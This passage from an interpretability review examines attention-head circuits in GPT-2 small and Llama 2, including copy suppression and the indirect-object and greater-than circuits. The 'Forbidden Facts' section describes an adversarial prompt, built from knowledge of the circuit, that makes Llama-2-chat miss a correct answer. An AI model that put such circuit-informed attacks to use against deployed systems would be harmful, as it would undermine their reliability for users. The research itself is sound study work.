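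The percentage covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect on the model's loss, and leaves out its effects through later heads. The procedure also keeps the head's own attention shares for the surviving tokens, so it does not test whether one could predict from the description how strongly the head will attend to "love" in a new sentence. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses. A stricter version of the procedure, which also reduced the head's query to the tokens being predicted, recovered less.

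The description of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small from ordinary text also accounts for results on narrower inputs. In an IOI sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, without any special rule for names. On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict the next token and 10.7 suppresses it. It ranks first among the model's heads both for suppressing the right name in IOI and for suppressing the right token in repeated random sequences.

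Head 10.7 can attend to an earlier token without matching a prefix. No token repeats in "All's fair in love and", so there is no prefix to match, yet 10.7 still attends to "love". From the random-token result alone, a researcher might have described 10.7 as a head that matches prefixes and lowers the score of the token it finds.

Copy suppression also helps explain why GPT-2 small still performs so well after its Name Movers are ablated. Once the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary", the Negative Name Movers have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation, and attributed 39% of the compensation to the two Negative Name Movers. The Backup Name Movers instead compensate by attending more to the name and copying it. The predicted token alone does not fully control either group, so this explanation of the compensation is incomplete.

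Other heads described as task-specific may also be copy suppressors. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) studied heads that help a model state a fact it has learned when the prompt contradicts it. Strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, which prompts containing only false claims could not have shown. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, whether the copied claim is true or false.

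### Heads with several unrelated functions

One broader description replaced several narrow ones for head 10.7, but a single description may not be enough for other heads. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines head 12.0 of another language model, which mostly raises the score of the next item in a series. The same head also produces acronyms. For example, it can attend to "Defense" and raise the score of "OSD". In other contexts it copies an earlier token or raises the score of a token greater than an earlier one. Series and comparisons of size have something in common, but acronyms are harder to include in the same description.

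Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common such heads are in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as "the current token occurred before". They examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten seemed related in only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

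The 90% figure is rough because it depends on human judgement about whether ten features belong together, and a reader who missed a shared pattern would count one function as several. The ranking also favours features that come mainly from one head, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model's predictions. A head could have ten unrelated features while one of them accounts for most of its effect, so the figure does not conflict with the finding that head 10.7 has one main role.

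They checked one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2 appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to predict the characters at the end of web addresses. On synthetic data for each task, ablating 10.2 increased the model's error more than ablating any other head in layer 10. This head is also a Backup Name Mover in the IOI circuit. Copying digits and copying names might be the same function, but finishing a web address seems to be a different one.

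Large models also have such heads. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an early-layer head that counts characters to work out the width of a line, and calls it polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. It is less certain whether the problem grows with model size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that larger models pack more functions into each head, but Campregher and colleagues found more specialised heads in larger models, at least for competition between facts and context.

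Ablation is harder to interpret when one head has several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that removing such a head disrupts all of its functions at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that one function may also be spread over several heads and be visible only in their combined output. A head that looks uninterpretable might therefore have several functions, or only part of one.

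### The dispute over narrow inputs

The case for narrow inputs is mainly practical. On IOI sentences, a researcher knows the right answer, can change one name and leave everything else alone, and can predict what each head should do. Researchers don't have this control over ordinary text. They can also use narrow tests to form hypotheses that they later check on broader inputs. Researchers had seen heads that lowered the right answer's score on IOI and on repeated sequences before McDougall and colleagues explained both by copy suppression.

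The argument against labels like "Negative Name Mover" is that they can give a false picture of the head as a whole, as well as an incomplete one. This label suggests a rule about names that head 10.7 does not follow, so someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the head to do nothing in a sentence without names. This matters especially to researchers who want to know whether a model will behave safely on unfamiliar inputs. An incomplete description of the real mechanism can still make correct predictions on those inputs, while a complete description of behaviour on one template may make none.

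One response is to train a small model only on the narrow task. Its heads would have fewer other functions to interfere, and the explanation could cover every input the model was built for. However, GPT-2 small learned IOI alongside other tasks, so a model trained only on IOI might solve it differently.

Testing on ordinary text does not settle the dispute either, because averaging can hide rare functions. Suppose a head does something unexpected on one token in 10,000, and removing the head there has ten times its usual effect. Those tokens would contribute only 0.1% of the average. A description could then explain 99% of the head's effect and still be entirely wrong about the inputs a researcher cares about. Narrow tests work better for such inputs, provided the researcher does not assume the result holds for all inputs.

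### Stating the scope of a claim

"Head 5.5 is an induction head" can mean that the head follows the induction rule on repeated random tokens, that it mostly does so in ordinary text, or that a particular task depends on the token it copies. The random-token test supports only the first meaning. The experiments on real text show that the head's matching rule also works there, but they don't measure what share of its effect comes from induction. In IOI sentences, the task does not depend on the token the head copies.

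A claim about a head therefore has to specify the inputs and whether it concerns where the head attends, what it writes or what later components use. For example, the evidence supports the claim that, in repeated random sequences, head 5.5 attends to the token after an earlier match, even when only one token matches.

A claim about a head's main role also needs a measure and a comparison, like those behind the 76.9% figure for head 10.7. The remaining 23.1% may contain one other function or many, and the figure doesn't rule out that the head does something else on a particular kind of sentence.

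## How can designed inputs separate two accounts of the same head?

Two descriptions of a head can both fit all of a researcher's measurements. To tell them apart, the researcher needs an input for which the descriptions give different predictions, and which changes as little else as possible.

A new sentence changes the input to every part of the model, so a different answer may not be caused by the head being studied. To isolate the head's effect, researchers can patch only its output from the new sentence into a run on the original one.

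### The repeated name or its position

The S-Inhibition Heads of the IOI circuit could reduce the Name Movers' attention to the first "John" in two ways. A token signal would carry the name "John", reducing attention to that name wherever it appears. A position signal would carry the position of the first "John", reducing attention to that position whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but patched in only the S-Inhibition Heads' output from a version with the first two names swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Running the model on the swapped sentence alone would not separate the two accounts, because "Mary" is still the right answer and either signal would lead to it. With the patch, a token signal would still steer the Name Movers away from "John", leaving the logit difference near its usual 3.55. A position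 signal would steer them away from the first name, which is "Mary" in the original sentence, and the model would favour "John". The logit difference was −0.99, so the heads must carry position.

They could still also carry the name. To measure both signals, Wang and colleagues built six datasets, one for each combination of an original or reversed position and an original, random or reversed name. The table gives an example of each combination and compares the results with the fitted formula, where p stands for position and t for the name (1 for original, 0 for random, −1 for reversed).

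| Sentence that supplies the patched output | p | t | Measured logit difference | 2.31p + 0.99t | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| When Anna and Peter …, Peter | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| When John and Mary …, John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
| When Peter and Anna …, Peter | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
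| When Mary and John …, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

The heads carry information about the name as well as the position. The results for p = 1 fall from 3.55 to 1.77, but they would all be the same if the heads carried only position. Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.41 to 4.93, depending on the name. Reversing the name lowers it by 1.78 with the original position and by 2.17 with the reversed one. A simple sum fits well because each effect is about the same size whatever the other signal is. When both signals are reversed, the Name Movers attend to S1 and copy it.

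The formula's predictions are too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average. This is just under 8% of the baseline, although Wang and colleagues give the mean error as 7%. A least-squares fit with a constant term gives the same two coefficients and a constant of 0.28, and reduces the average error to 0.10. The constant means that the model's output slightly favours IO even when the signals cancel out, possibly because the rest of the model still receives the original sentence.

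"Position" could also mean either S1's absolute position in the text or only its distance from S2. Wang and colleagues tested this with longer prefixes, which move both names further along but keep the distance between S1 and S2 the same. Patching from these sentences left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56, so the signal does not depend on absolute position. They expect most of the signal to be about distance. However, a longer prefix also keeps the names in the same order, so a signal meaning "the second of the two names" would give the same result. Adding words between S1 and S2 would separate the two possibilities, because it changes the distance but not the order.

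Wang and colleagues used the same approach to find where the position signal comes from. When they patched in the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from sentences with an altered position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore supply the position but hardly any information about the name, which the random-token tests could not show. The name probably reaches the S-Inhibition Heads more directly, because they give S2 about half of their attention.

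### A greater-than circuit on other sentences

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced this behaviour to seven attention heads, which bring the start year to the last position, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11, which raise the scores of larger numbers.

If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p_y is the probability of the two-digit number y, their main measure is

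probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

The model's probability difference averages 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real sentence only to the circuit's paths and gave the rest of the model the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. The probability difference was then 72.7%, so the circuit recovered about 89% of the model's performance.

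A larger number is always correct in this template, so the circuit might work only for the phrase "lasted from … to", or it might compare numbers whenever the text calls for a larger one. It might also make larger numbers more likely where they are wrong. Hanna and colleagues tested these possibilities with other prompts, using various numbers in place of the 1732 and 732 shown here.

| Prompt | Right answers | What GPT-2 small favours | Performance recovered by the circuit |
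|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | 98.8% |
| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
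| 1732 is smaller than 17 | Above 32 | 32 | Other components do the work |

The circuit also handles most of the price prompt, so it isn't specific to one phrase or even to years. The list of numbers needs MLP 7 and two more heads, which bring the recovery to 90.3%. Similar tasks therefore use overlapping but not always identical circuits.

The prompts also show that GPT-2 small uses the circuit even when the text doesn't call for a larger number. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, but the model uses the same circuit and favours later numbers. Disrupting parts of the circuit improves its answers. The BC prompt is less clear, because the sentence could in principle continue with a year AD. The model fails in the opposite way on "1732 is smaller than 17". It relies on other components and repeats 32, although the circuit could have given a right answer.

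Hanna and colleagues also used lists of numbers in random order, which give no reason to predict a larger or a smaller number next. After short lists, GPT-2 small mostly predicted numbers above the last one. The share of predictions below it rose with the length of the list and reached half at 20 numbers. The same circuit produced these predictions, so it may favor larger numbers almost by default when one number follows another.

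The term "greater-than circuit" leads to correct predictions of GPT-2 small's mistakes on these prompts if it describes what the components do when they are active, but not if it means that the model understands which comparison a sentence requires. That description doesn't specify when the components become active, and Hanna and colleagues leave that question open. The prompts also can't show whether the MLP blocks compare two numbers or look up a memorised set of larger ones, because both would give the same output. Hanna and colleagues think the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

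### Suppressing false statements or suppressing copies

A changed prompt also led Campregher and colleagues to conclude that the heads that help a model resist a false statement suppress copying in general. Ortu and colleagues, whose experiments they repeated, had suggested that these heads suppress the copying of false statements. The original prompts contradict a fact, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". In GPT-2 small, the heads are 10.7 and 11.10, the two Negative Name Movers of the IOI circuit.

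Since the original prompts always contain a false statement, both descriptions predict that strengthening the heads will produce more right answers. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention the heads give to the stated answer by a factor α. The unmodified model (α = 1) answered 412 of 10,000 prompts correctly, and with α = 10 it answered 5,274 correctly.

They then replaced every false answer with the true one, so the example about Australia began by stating that its official language is English. Strengthening the heads should now make little difference if they suppress only false statements, but it should make the model worse if they suppress copying in general. GPT-2 small got steadily worse, with under 90% of its answers right at α = 5 and under 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B, with its own set of heads strengthened, also fell below 70% at α = 10. When it failed, it mostly produced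 "the" or "also".

This favours general copy suppression, but part of the fall may be damage from the intervention. Multiplying attention by ten is a large change, and at α = 100 GPT-2 small answered only 70 of the 10,000 original prompts correctly. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers. Up to α = 10, the model mostly kept copying the false answer, so strengthening just any head does not produce the effect. The control used prompts with false statements, and repeating it with true ones would show how much of the fall is specific to the suppressing heads.

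The dataset could also mislead because the subject of the sentence contains the right answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as when a product's name includes its maker. The model could then answer by copying from the subject, without recalling anything. At α = 10, GPT-2 small was right on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Ortu and colleagues had called the heads "factual recall heads", but much of the improvement in GPT-2 small seems to come from replacing one kind of copying with another. In Pythia-6.9B the gap was much smaller, and strengthening the heads raised accuracy from about 30% to about 40% on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer.

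Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads depend on the grammar of the prompt. They rewrote the two sentences in three forms, such as "Consider Australia. Its official language is", and tried all nine combinations. Strengthening the heads to α = 5 or α = 10 increased the number of right answers in every combination. The unmodified model copied the false answer most reliably when both sentences had the same form, and the strengthened model gave the most right answers, 7,651, when the forms differed. This fits a copying account, since similar sentences give the model more to match.

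How much each "general" head contributed still depended strongly on the type of answer, such as a place or a language. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer for some types and the true one for others. Its average contribution over the dataset was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a researcher looking only at the average would have ignored it.

### A forbidden word in Llama 2

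In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a head's attention to predict a failure, then produced it. (A different group described the IOI circuit.) They told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully in one word, but never to say a particular forbidden word. Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding some other word.

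To find the parts responsible, they split the model's final residual stream into 1,057 contributions: one from the initial embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLP blocks. They took each contribution from a run in which the right answer was forbidden and patched it into a run in which another word was forbidden. Patching 35 of them together, 28 from attention heads and seven from MLP blocks, reproduced the full suppression.

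A simple description of these heads is that they find the forbidden word and lower its score. The ten most important heads fit this fairly well. On average they gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the other heads, and most of them lower the score of whatever token they attend to. But the heads vary widely. Head 18.9, the most important, gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, while another in the group gave it 0.04%. The leading heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so the instruction alone could not explain their attention.

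This suggests another description, in which some heads suppress whatever they attend to and sometimes attend to words that aren't forbidden. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the prompt contains a word that attracts one of these heads but isn't forbidden. Tony Wang and colleagues found that "California" attracts head 27.29. They took the prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge, forbade the irrelevant word "floor", and changed "an obedient assistant" to "an obedient assistant from California". If the heads suppressed only the forbidden word, this change should not have made the model less likely to answer "California", and might even have made it more likely, since language models tend to repeat words from the prompt.

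The probability of "California" fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco", a wrong answer, became the most likely output. To check that the suppressing heads were responsible, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from the run without "from California". Restoring the strongest head this way raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%, and restoring the top three raised it to 59.9%. Also restoring the top four MLP blocks raised it to 94.3%. The components that suppress forbidden words therefore caused nearly all of the failure.

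The same change also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, though less clearly. The most likely response changed from "California", at 93.9%, to "Sure thing!", at 47.5%. This might be the same suppression, or the extra words might have made the model less likely to follow the one-word instruction. Tony Wang and colleagues found no such attack on the 70-billion-parameter model. They had studied the heads' attention in detail only in the smallest model, so they could not say whether the largest was more robust or they had not searched hard enough.

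They concluded that Llama 2 uses messy heuristics even for a task with a trivial algorithm, and that explaining advanced models well enough to guarantee their behaviour may be extremely difficult. They also gave two reasons this might not follow. The model may not be very capable, in which case a stronger one could have simpler mechanisms. Heads and MLP blocks may also be the wrong units, which would make a simple mechanism look complicated.

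A critic replied that the attack supports the opposite conclusion, because the researchers had predicted a surprising failure by studying the model's mechanism. The researchers answered that this depends on what counts as understanding. They agreed that the analysis had predicted something non-trivial. But the attack works only on some prompts, and they doubted that even a hundred pages would be enough to state exactly when it succeeds.

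The experiment is good evidence about what the heads do, since the failure was predicted and patching traced it to them, but it gives little support to any complete account of how the model avoids forbidden words. The few published examples also don't show how often the prediction fails. A better test would use the heads' attention to predict which of a few hundred prompts an added word would break, then count the correct predictions. If most were correct, the attack's unreliability would look more like a gap in the rule than a sign that no short rule exists.

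### A classifier for parentheses

Designed inputs are easier to find when the whole task has a simple algorithm. One group of researchers examined a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On random strings it is right 99.99% of the time. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- it has as many opening as closing parentheses
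- reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones.

The researchers first proposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry out the count test and head 2.1 carries out the right-to-left test. To check this, they replaced each head's output with its output on a random string that gave the same result on that head's test. If a head passes on only the result of its test, the replacement should not hurt performance. They scored the explanation by how much of the model's performance remained, with 100% for the intact model and 0% for a model with shuffled answers. The proposal scored 88%, which looked good.

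The researchers' original description of heads 1.0 and 2.0 was wrong. A string such as ")(()" has equal numbers of each parenthesis, so it passes the count test, but it can't be balanced because it starts with a closing one. If head 2.0 only counted parentheses, it would push the model towards "balanced" on such strings, but it pushed towards "unbalanced". The researchers could not have learned this from the model's final answer, because every string of this kind also fails the right-to-left test, so head 2.1 alone could have made the model answer "unbalanced". When they added a check on the first parenthesis to their description of heads 1.0 and 2.0, the score rose to 93%.

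Without these strings, the researchers would have had little reason to doubt the 88% score. On random strings, "equal numbers" and "equal numbers, starting with an opening parenthesis" usually give the same result, so a description based on the wrong property still scores well. The new description is also incomplete, because head 2.0 still pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the right-to-left test.

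A more detailed version of the whole explanation scored 72%, which is lower than a trivial model would score. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have had a loss of about 0.57 and a score of about 87%. The model with the replaced outputs had a loss of 1.22. The researchers acknowledged the problem but argued that the loss exaggerates it, because the altered model remains very confident and each mistake therefore adds a lot to the loss. Its accuracy supports their argument to some extent. It classified 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

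## What happened when sentences were written to break the indirect-object circuit?

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small follows a simple procedure that drops every name occurring twice and outputs the one that remains. If both names occur twice, the procedure has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote sentences that repeat both names to see whether GPT-2 small would fail on them.

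### Repeating both names

They took their ordinary templates and inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, as in this example:

John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to

The right answer is still "Mary". But "Mary" now occurs twice (IO1 and IO2), as "John" does (S1 and S2), so repetition no longer distinguishes the two names.

The inserted sentence was one of five: the person had a good day, was tired, was enjoying the situation, enjoyed being with a friend, or "was an enthusiast person". Wang and colleagues chose sentences unrelated to the context to avoid giving any new hint about who receives the drink.

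A small model might do worse just because the passage is longer or mentions a name one extra time. As a control, Wang and colleagues used the same templates but made the inserted sentence about the subject, as in "John had a good day". "John" then occurs three times and "Mary" only once, so the procedure still outputs "Mary".

| Sentences | Mentions of IO and S | Logit difference | Probability of IO | Wrong name preferred |
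|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 1 and 2 | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | 1 and 3 | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 2 and 2 | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Adding a sentence doesn't by itself hurt performance, since the model did slightly better when the added sentence was about John. When it was about Mary, the average logit difference fell by 2.32, or about 65%, to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one about 33 times as often. For a single example, a logit difference of 1.23 makes "Mary" only 3.4 times as probable as "John", compared with about 35 times at the ordinary average.

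### Evidence for repetition and against the algorithm

The drop supports the claim that GPT-2 small uses repetition to tell the names apart. A human reader has no more trouble with the sentence about Mary's day than with the one about John's. Without the explanation, there would be little reason to expect one sentence to worsen the model's performance and the other to improve it slightly.

But the drop is smaller than the stated algorithm predicts. If the model removed both names, the logit difference should be close to zero, and the model should prefer the wrong name about half the time. Instead, it preferred the right name in 76.6% of the sentences.

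These sentences also test the rival rule, that the model drops the subject of the last clause, because the two rules lead to different predictions when both names occur twice.

| Rule | Ordinary IOI | Extra S | Extra IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every name that occurs twice | Mary | Mary | No preference |
| Drop the subject of the last clause | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Choose the name with fewer mentions | Mary | Mary | No preference |
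| What GPT-2 small does | Mary, 99.3% | Mary, 99.6% | Mary, 76.6% |

None of the rules fits the last column. The rule about the last clause explains why the model is usually right but not why it does so much worse than before, while the other two explain the drop but not why the model is usually right. Those two also make the same predictions throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the model detects that a name has occurred before or keeps some kind of count.

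Repetition could make GPT-2 small less likely to choose a name without ruling it out, while some other cue still favours "Mary". This looser description fits the result, but it would have fitted a logit difference of 0.5 or 3 just as well. To predict a particular value, it would have to specify the other cue and how strongly it affects the model's choice.

Wang and colleagues cautioned that the sentences are simple enough for someone to have found them without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. The prediction also does not depend on most of the circuit's details, since anyone who suspected that the model detects repeated names could have made it without knowing which of the 144 heads detect them.

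They also did not fully understand why the attack works. In the adversarial sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads attend to IO2 as well as S2. The original analysis does not cover this behaviour, because only the subject's name repeats in the ordinary IOI sentences and no name repeats in the three-name sentences used for ablation. They measured only the full model's answers on the adversarial sentences, and suggested studying the circuit on them next.

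### Running the circuit on the same kind of sentence

Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both GPT-2 small and the published circuit on two sets of sentences. The indirect object occurs twice in the first set, DoubleIO, as in the original attack, and three times in the second, TripleIO. The subject still occurs twice in both.

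| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.604 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 1.947 |

The first two columns of numbers are average logit differences. By that measure, the circuit does better at the task than the full model, and it still favors the right name by a wide margin on sentences where its algorithm should fail.

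The circuit fails as an explanation here, though, because a ratio far above 1 is as much a mismatch as one far below it. A circuit with no preference between the two names would score 0 on TripleIO, which is 1.227 away from the model's score and closer to it than the published circuit's score.

Adding another mention of the indirect object lowers the model's score by 0.89 but raises the circuit's by 0.45. A researcher who used the circuit to look for the model's weaknesses would conclude that these extra mentions are harmless, or even helpful.

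### How ablation points the circuit at the answer

Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 Hacking". It results from a detail of the circuit that makes no difference on ordinary IOI sentences. The circuit specifies both its heads and the positions where each one runs. Its Duplicate Token Heads run only at S2, and ablation replaces their output at every other position.

In an ordinary IOI sentence, S2 is the only place where a name repeats, so the circuit loses little. In a DoubleIO sentence, a name also repeats at IO2, and the model and the circuit treat that position differently:

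| Position | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| IO2, the second "Mary" | Duplicate Token Heads signal that "Mary" has occurred before | Ablation removes this signal |
| S2, the second "John" | Duplicate Token Heads signal that "John" has occurred before | The same signal |
| Last token | S-Inhibition Heads collect signals about both names | S-Inhibition Heads collect a signal about "John" only |
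| Output | The signals partly cancel, and the preference for "Mary" is weaker | Name Movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary" |

Head 8.6, one of the four S-Inhibition Heads, illustrates the third step. In the full model, it splits its attention between S2 and IO2, so it passes on evidence against both names. In the circuit, only S2 is still marked as a repeated name, so Head 8.6 attends mostly to S2 and the Name Movers receive evidence only against "John".

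The researcher has to label one token S2 before running the circuit, which requires knowing which name is the subject and therefore which name is the right answer. The ablation then keeps the duplicate signal at S2 and removes it everywhere else, so the researcher's label, rather than the circuit, determines that "John" is the name to avoid.

A direct check would be to ablate the Duplicate Token Heads at S2 but keep them running at IO2. If the S2 Hacking explanation is right, the circuit should now score "John" above "Mary".

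S2 Hacking explains why extra mentions of "Mary" don't lower the circuit's score, but not why the score rises between DoubleIO and TripleIO. The score may rise because the Name Movers have more copies of "Mary" to attend to and no signal steering them away from any copy.

### Restoring the missing paths

If the circuit fails because it cannot detect the repetition at IO2, letting it do so should bring it closer to the model. Nainani and colleagues tested this by adding paths from different input tokens to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. The circuit came closest to the model on DoubleIO when they added ten edges from IO2, and on TripleIO when they added the same ten edges and ten more from IO3, without adding a head in either case.

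The indirect object repeats at these positions, so they are the ones to expect if S2 Hacking was the cause. Adding paths from other tokens, which repeat nothing, did not work as well. This difference is better evidence than the improved scores alone, because anyone who tries enough additions to a circuit will usually find one that improves its score.

The repaired circuits' logit differences are smaller than the model's, with ratios of about 0.77 on DoubleIO and 0.79 on TripleIO. (The paper's table gives 0.778 for TripleIO, but the logit differences beside it work out to 0.79.) On TripleIO, the ratio was 2.586 before the repair, so the repaired circuit is much closer to the model. On DoubleIO, the repaired circuit is only slightly closer, because the ratio was 0.285 above 1 before the repair and is about 0.23 below 1 after it.

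The model could therefore have another source of evidence for "Mary" that neither circuit contains. The original circuit didn't need one, because it received only the evidence against "John". Once the circuit also receives the evidence against "Mary", it favours "Mary" less strongly than the model does.

### The order of the first two names

The three-step procedure does not depend on which name comes first, but the order strongly affects GPT-2 small's output when both names repeat. Nainani and colleagues found that the model's average logit difference was 2.829 when the indirect object came first ("Mary and John") and 1.199 when the subject did ("John and Mary"). They traced the effect to head 2.2, one of the circuit's two Previous Token Heads. The original explanation gives this head the same task in both orders, so it does not predict the difference.

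Later work suggests that the order also matters in ordinary IOI sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model answered correctly. For each head that attends to a token, the method splits the output of earlier components into many small signals, then removes the most important signals one at a time until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the cause of the attention.

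They then grouped the sentences by how many signals their circuits shared. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording of the template made little difference. Many signals were the same in both groups, but those that direct Name Mover 9.9's attention were very different. These signals mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair when the subject comes first. That cue isn't available when the indirect object comes first, and 9.9 relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

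If this is right, GPT-2 small has at least one way to find the indirect object in ordinary sentences other than removing repeated names. Language models wrote and graded the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. The division into two groups does not depend on the descriptions.

The two findings are hard to reconcile. In "John and Mary went to the store", Mary is the second name in the pair, and adding a sentence about her day doesn't change that. The cue should therefore protect the model from the attack when the subject comes first, but the attack does more damage in that order. Either the cue has little effect when both names repeat, or the inserted text disrupts it. Tracing the same signals in DoubleIO sentences would show which explanation is right.

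### Why the two papers report different scores

Both names occur twice in the original attack and in DoubleIO, yet the model averages 1.23 on the original attack and 2.118 on DoubleIO. The order of the names could account for most of this difference. The 1.23 is close to the 1.199 that Nainani and colleagues found when the subject comes first, as it does in the example that Wang and colleagues give. But Wang and colleagues built the attack from templates that they otherwise used in both orders, so order may not be the whole explanation.

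The insertions also differ in punctuation. Wang and colleagues made the inserted text a separate sentence, while Nainani and colleagues joined it to the rest with a comma. A full stop might make GPT-2 small process what follows as a new passage, or it might have no effect. Testing both kinds of insertion in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

The original attack's 1.23 is also nearly equal to the model's score of 1.227 on TripleIO. This looks like a coincidence, since the indirect object occurs three times in TripleIO and only twice in the attack.

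Readers should also be careful with percentages. Nainani and colleagues give a figure of 89% for DoubleIO, which seems much better than the 76.6% of right answers under the original attack. But 89% is what results from converting the average logit difference into a probability for a choice between two names:

1 / (1 + e^−2.118) ≈ 0.89

This percentage differs from the share of sentences the model gets right. On ordinary IOI sentences, the same conversion turns 3.55 into 97%, but the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

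Some variation is normal even without an attack. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured an average of 3.73 on ordinary IOI sentences with 16 names, seven places and seven objects, and found no sentence in its sample for which the model preferred the wrong name. The difference between 1.23 and 2.118 is much larger than this normal variation, so the choice of names and places is unlikely to be the main cause.

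### A general circuit or a wrong algorithm?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well. GPT-2 small still uses all of the circuit's heads when repetition is no longer a reliable guide, and the repairs only give some of those heads more input. On this view, the published circuit contains the right heads, but they were described too narrowly.

These experiments do support the descriptions of individual heads. The Duplicate Token Heads were described as detecting repetition, and restoring their input at the indirect object's repetitions has roughly the effect this description predicts. The S-Inhibition Heads also seem to have the same effect on "Mary" as on "John".

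The opposite reading is that the published circuit was missing edges and its algorithm was wrong. A circuit consists of edges as well as heads, and without the missing edges it incorrectly predicts how these sentences affect the model. Adding the edges doesn't make the algorithm correct. The algorithm drops both names, which should leave no preference between them, but the model and both repaired circuits still favour "Mary".

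The evidence that the circuit needs no new heads is also weaker than it seems. The repairs only added paths into heads already in the circuit, so they could not have revealed a head outside it. Since both repaired circuits miss more than a fifth of the model's score, other heads may well contribute.

Wang and colleagues could reply that they explained one task on one family of sentences, which doesn't include sentences with two repeated names. This is a fair defence of the circuit, since they tested it only on that family. It is a weaker defence of the algorithm, because "Remove all names that are duplicated" still has a clear meaning when two names are duplicated, and they relied on that meaning to design the attack.

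Both readings rest on the same measurements and differ mainly over whether "the circuit" means a set of heads or a set of heads with fixed connections. The set of heads carries over to the new sentences fairly well, though perhaps not completely, but the set with fixed connections does not.

The repairs also suggest a better description of the circuit. They handle DoubleIO and TripleIO as exceptions, adding ten edges for the first and 20 for the second, and a fourth mention of "Mary" would presumably need ten more. A single rule could replace these exceptions: the Duplicate Token Heads run wherever a name repeats, and each repetition makes the model less likely to predict that name. This rule gives the right connections for ordinary IOI sentences, DoubleIO and TripleIO, and it can be tested on sentences with four mentions, which nobody has yet used to design the circuit.

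Such a rule would also have to be a matter of degree, because a third mention of the indirect object lowers the model's score further, even though "Mary" already counts as a duplicated name after the second mention.

### Mistakes on ordinary sentences

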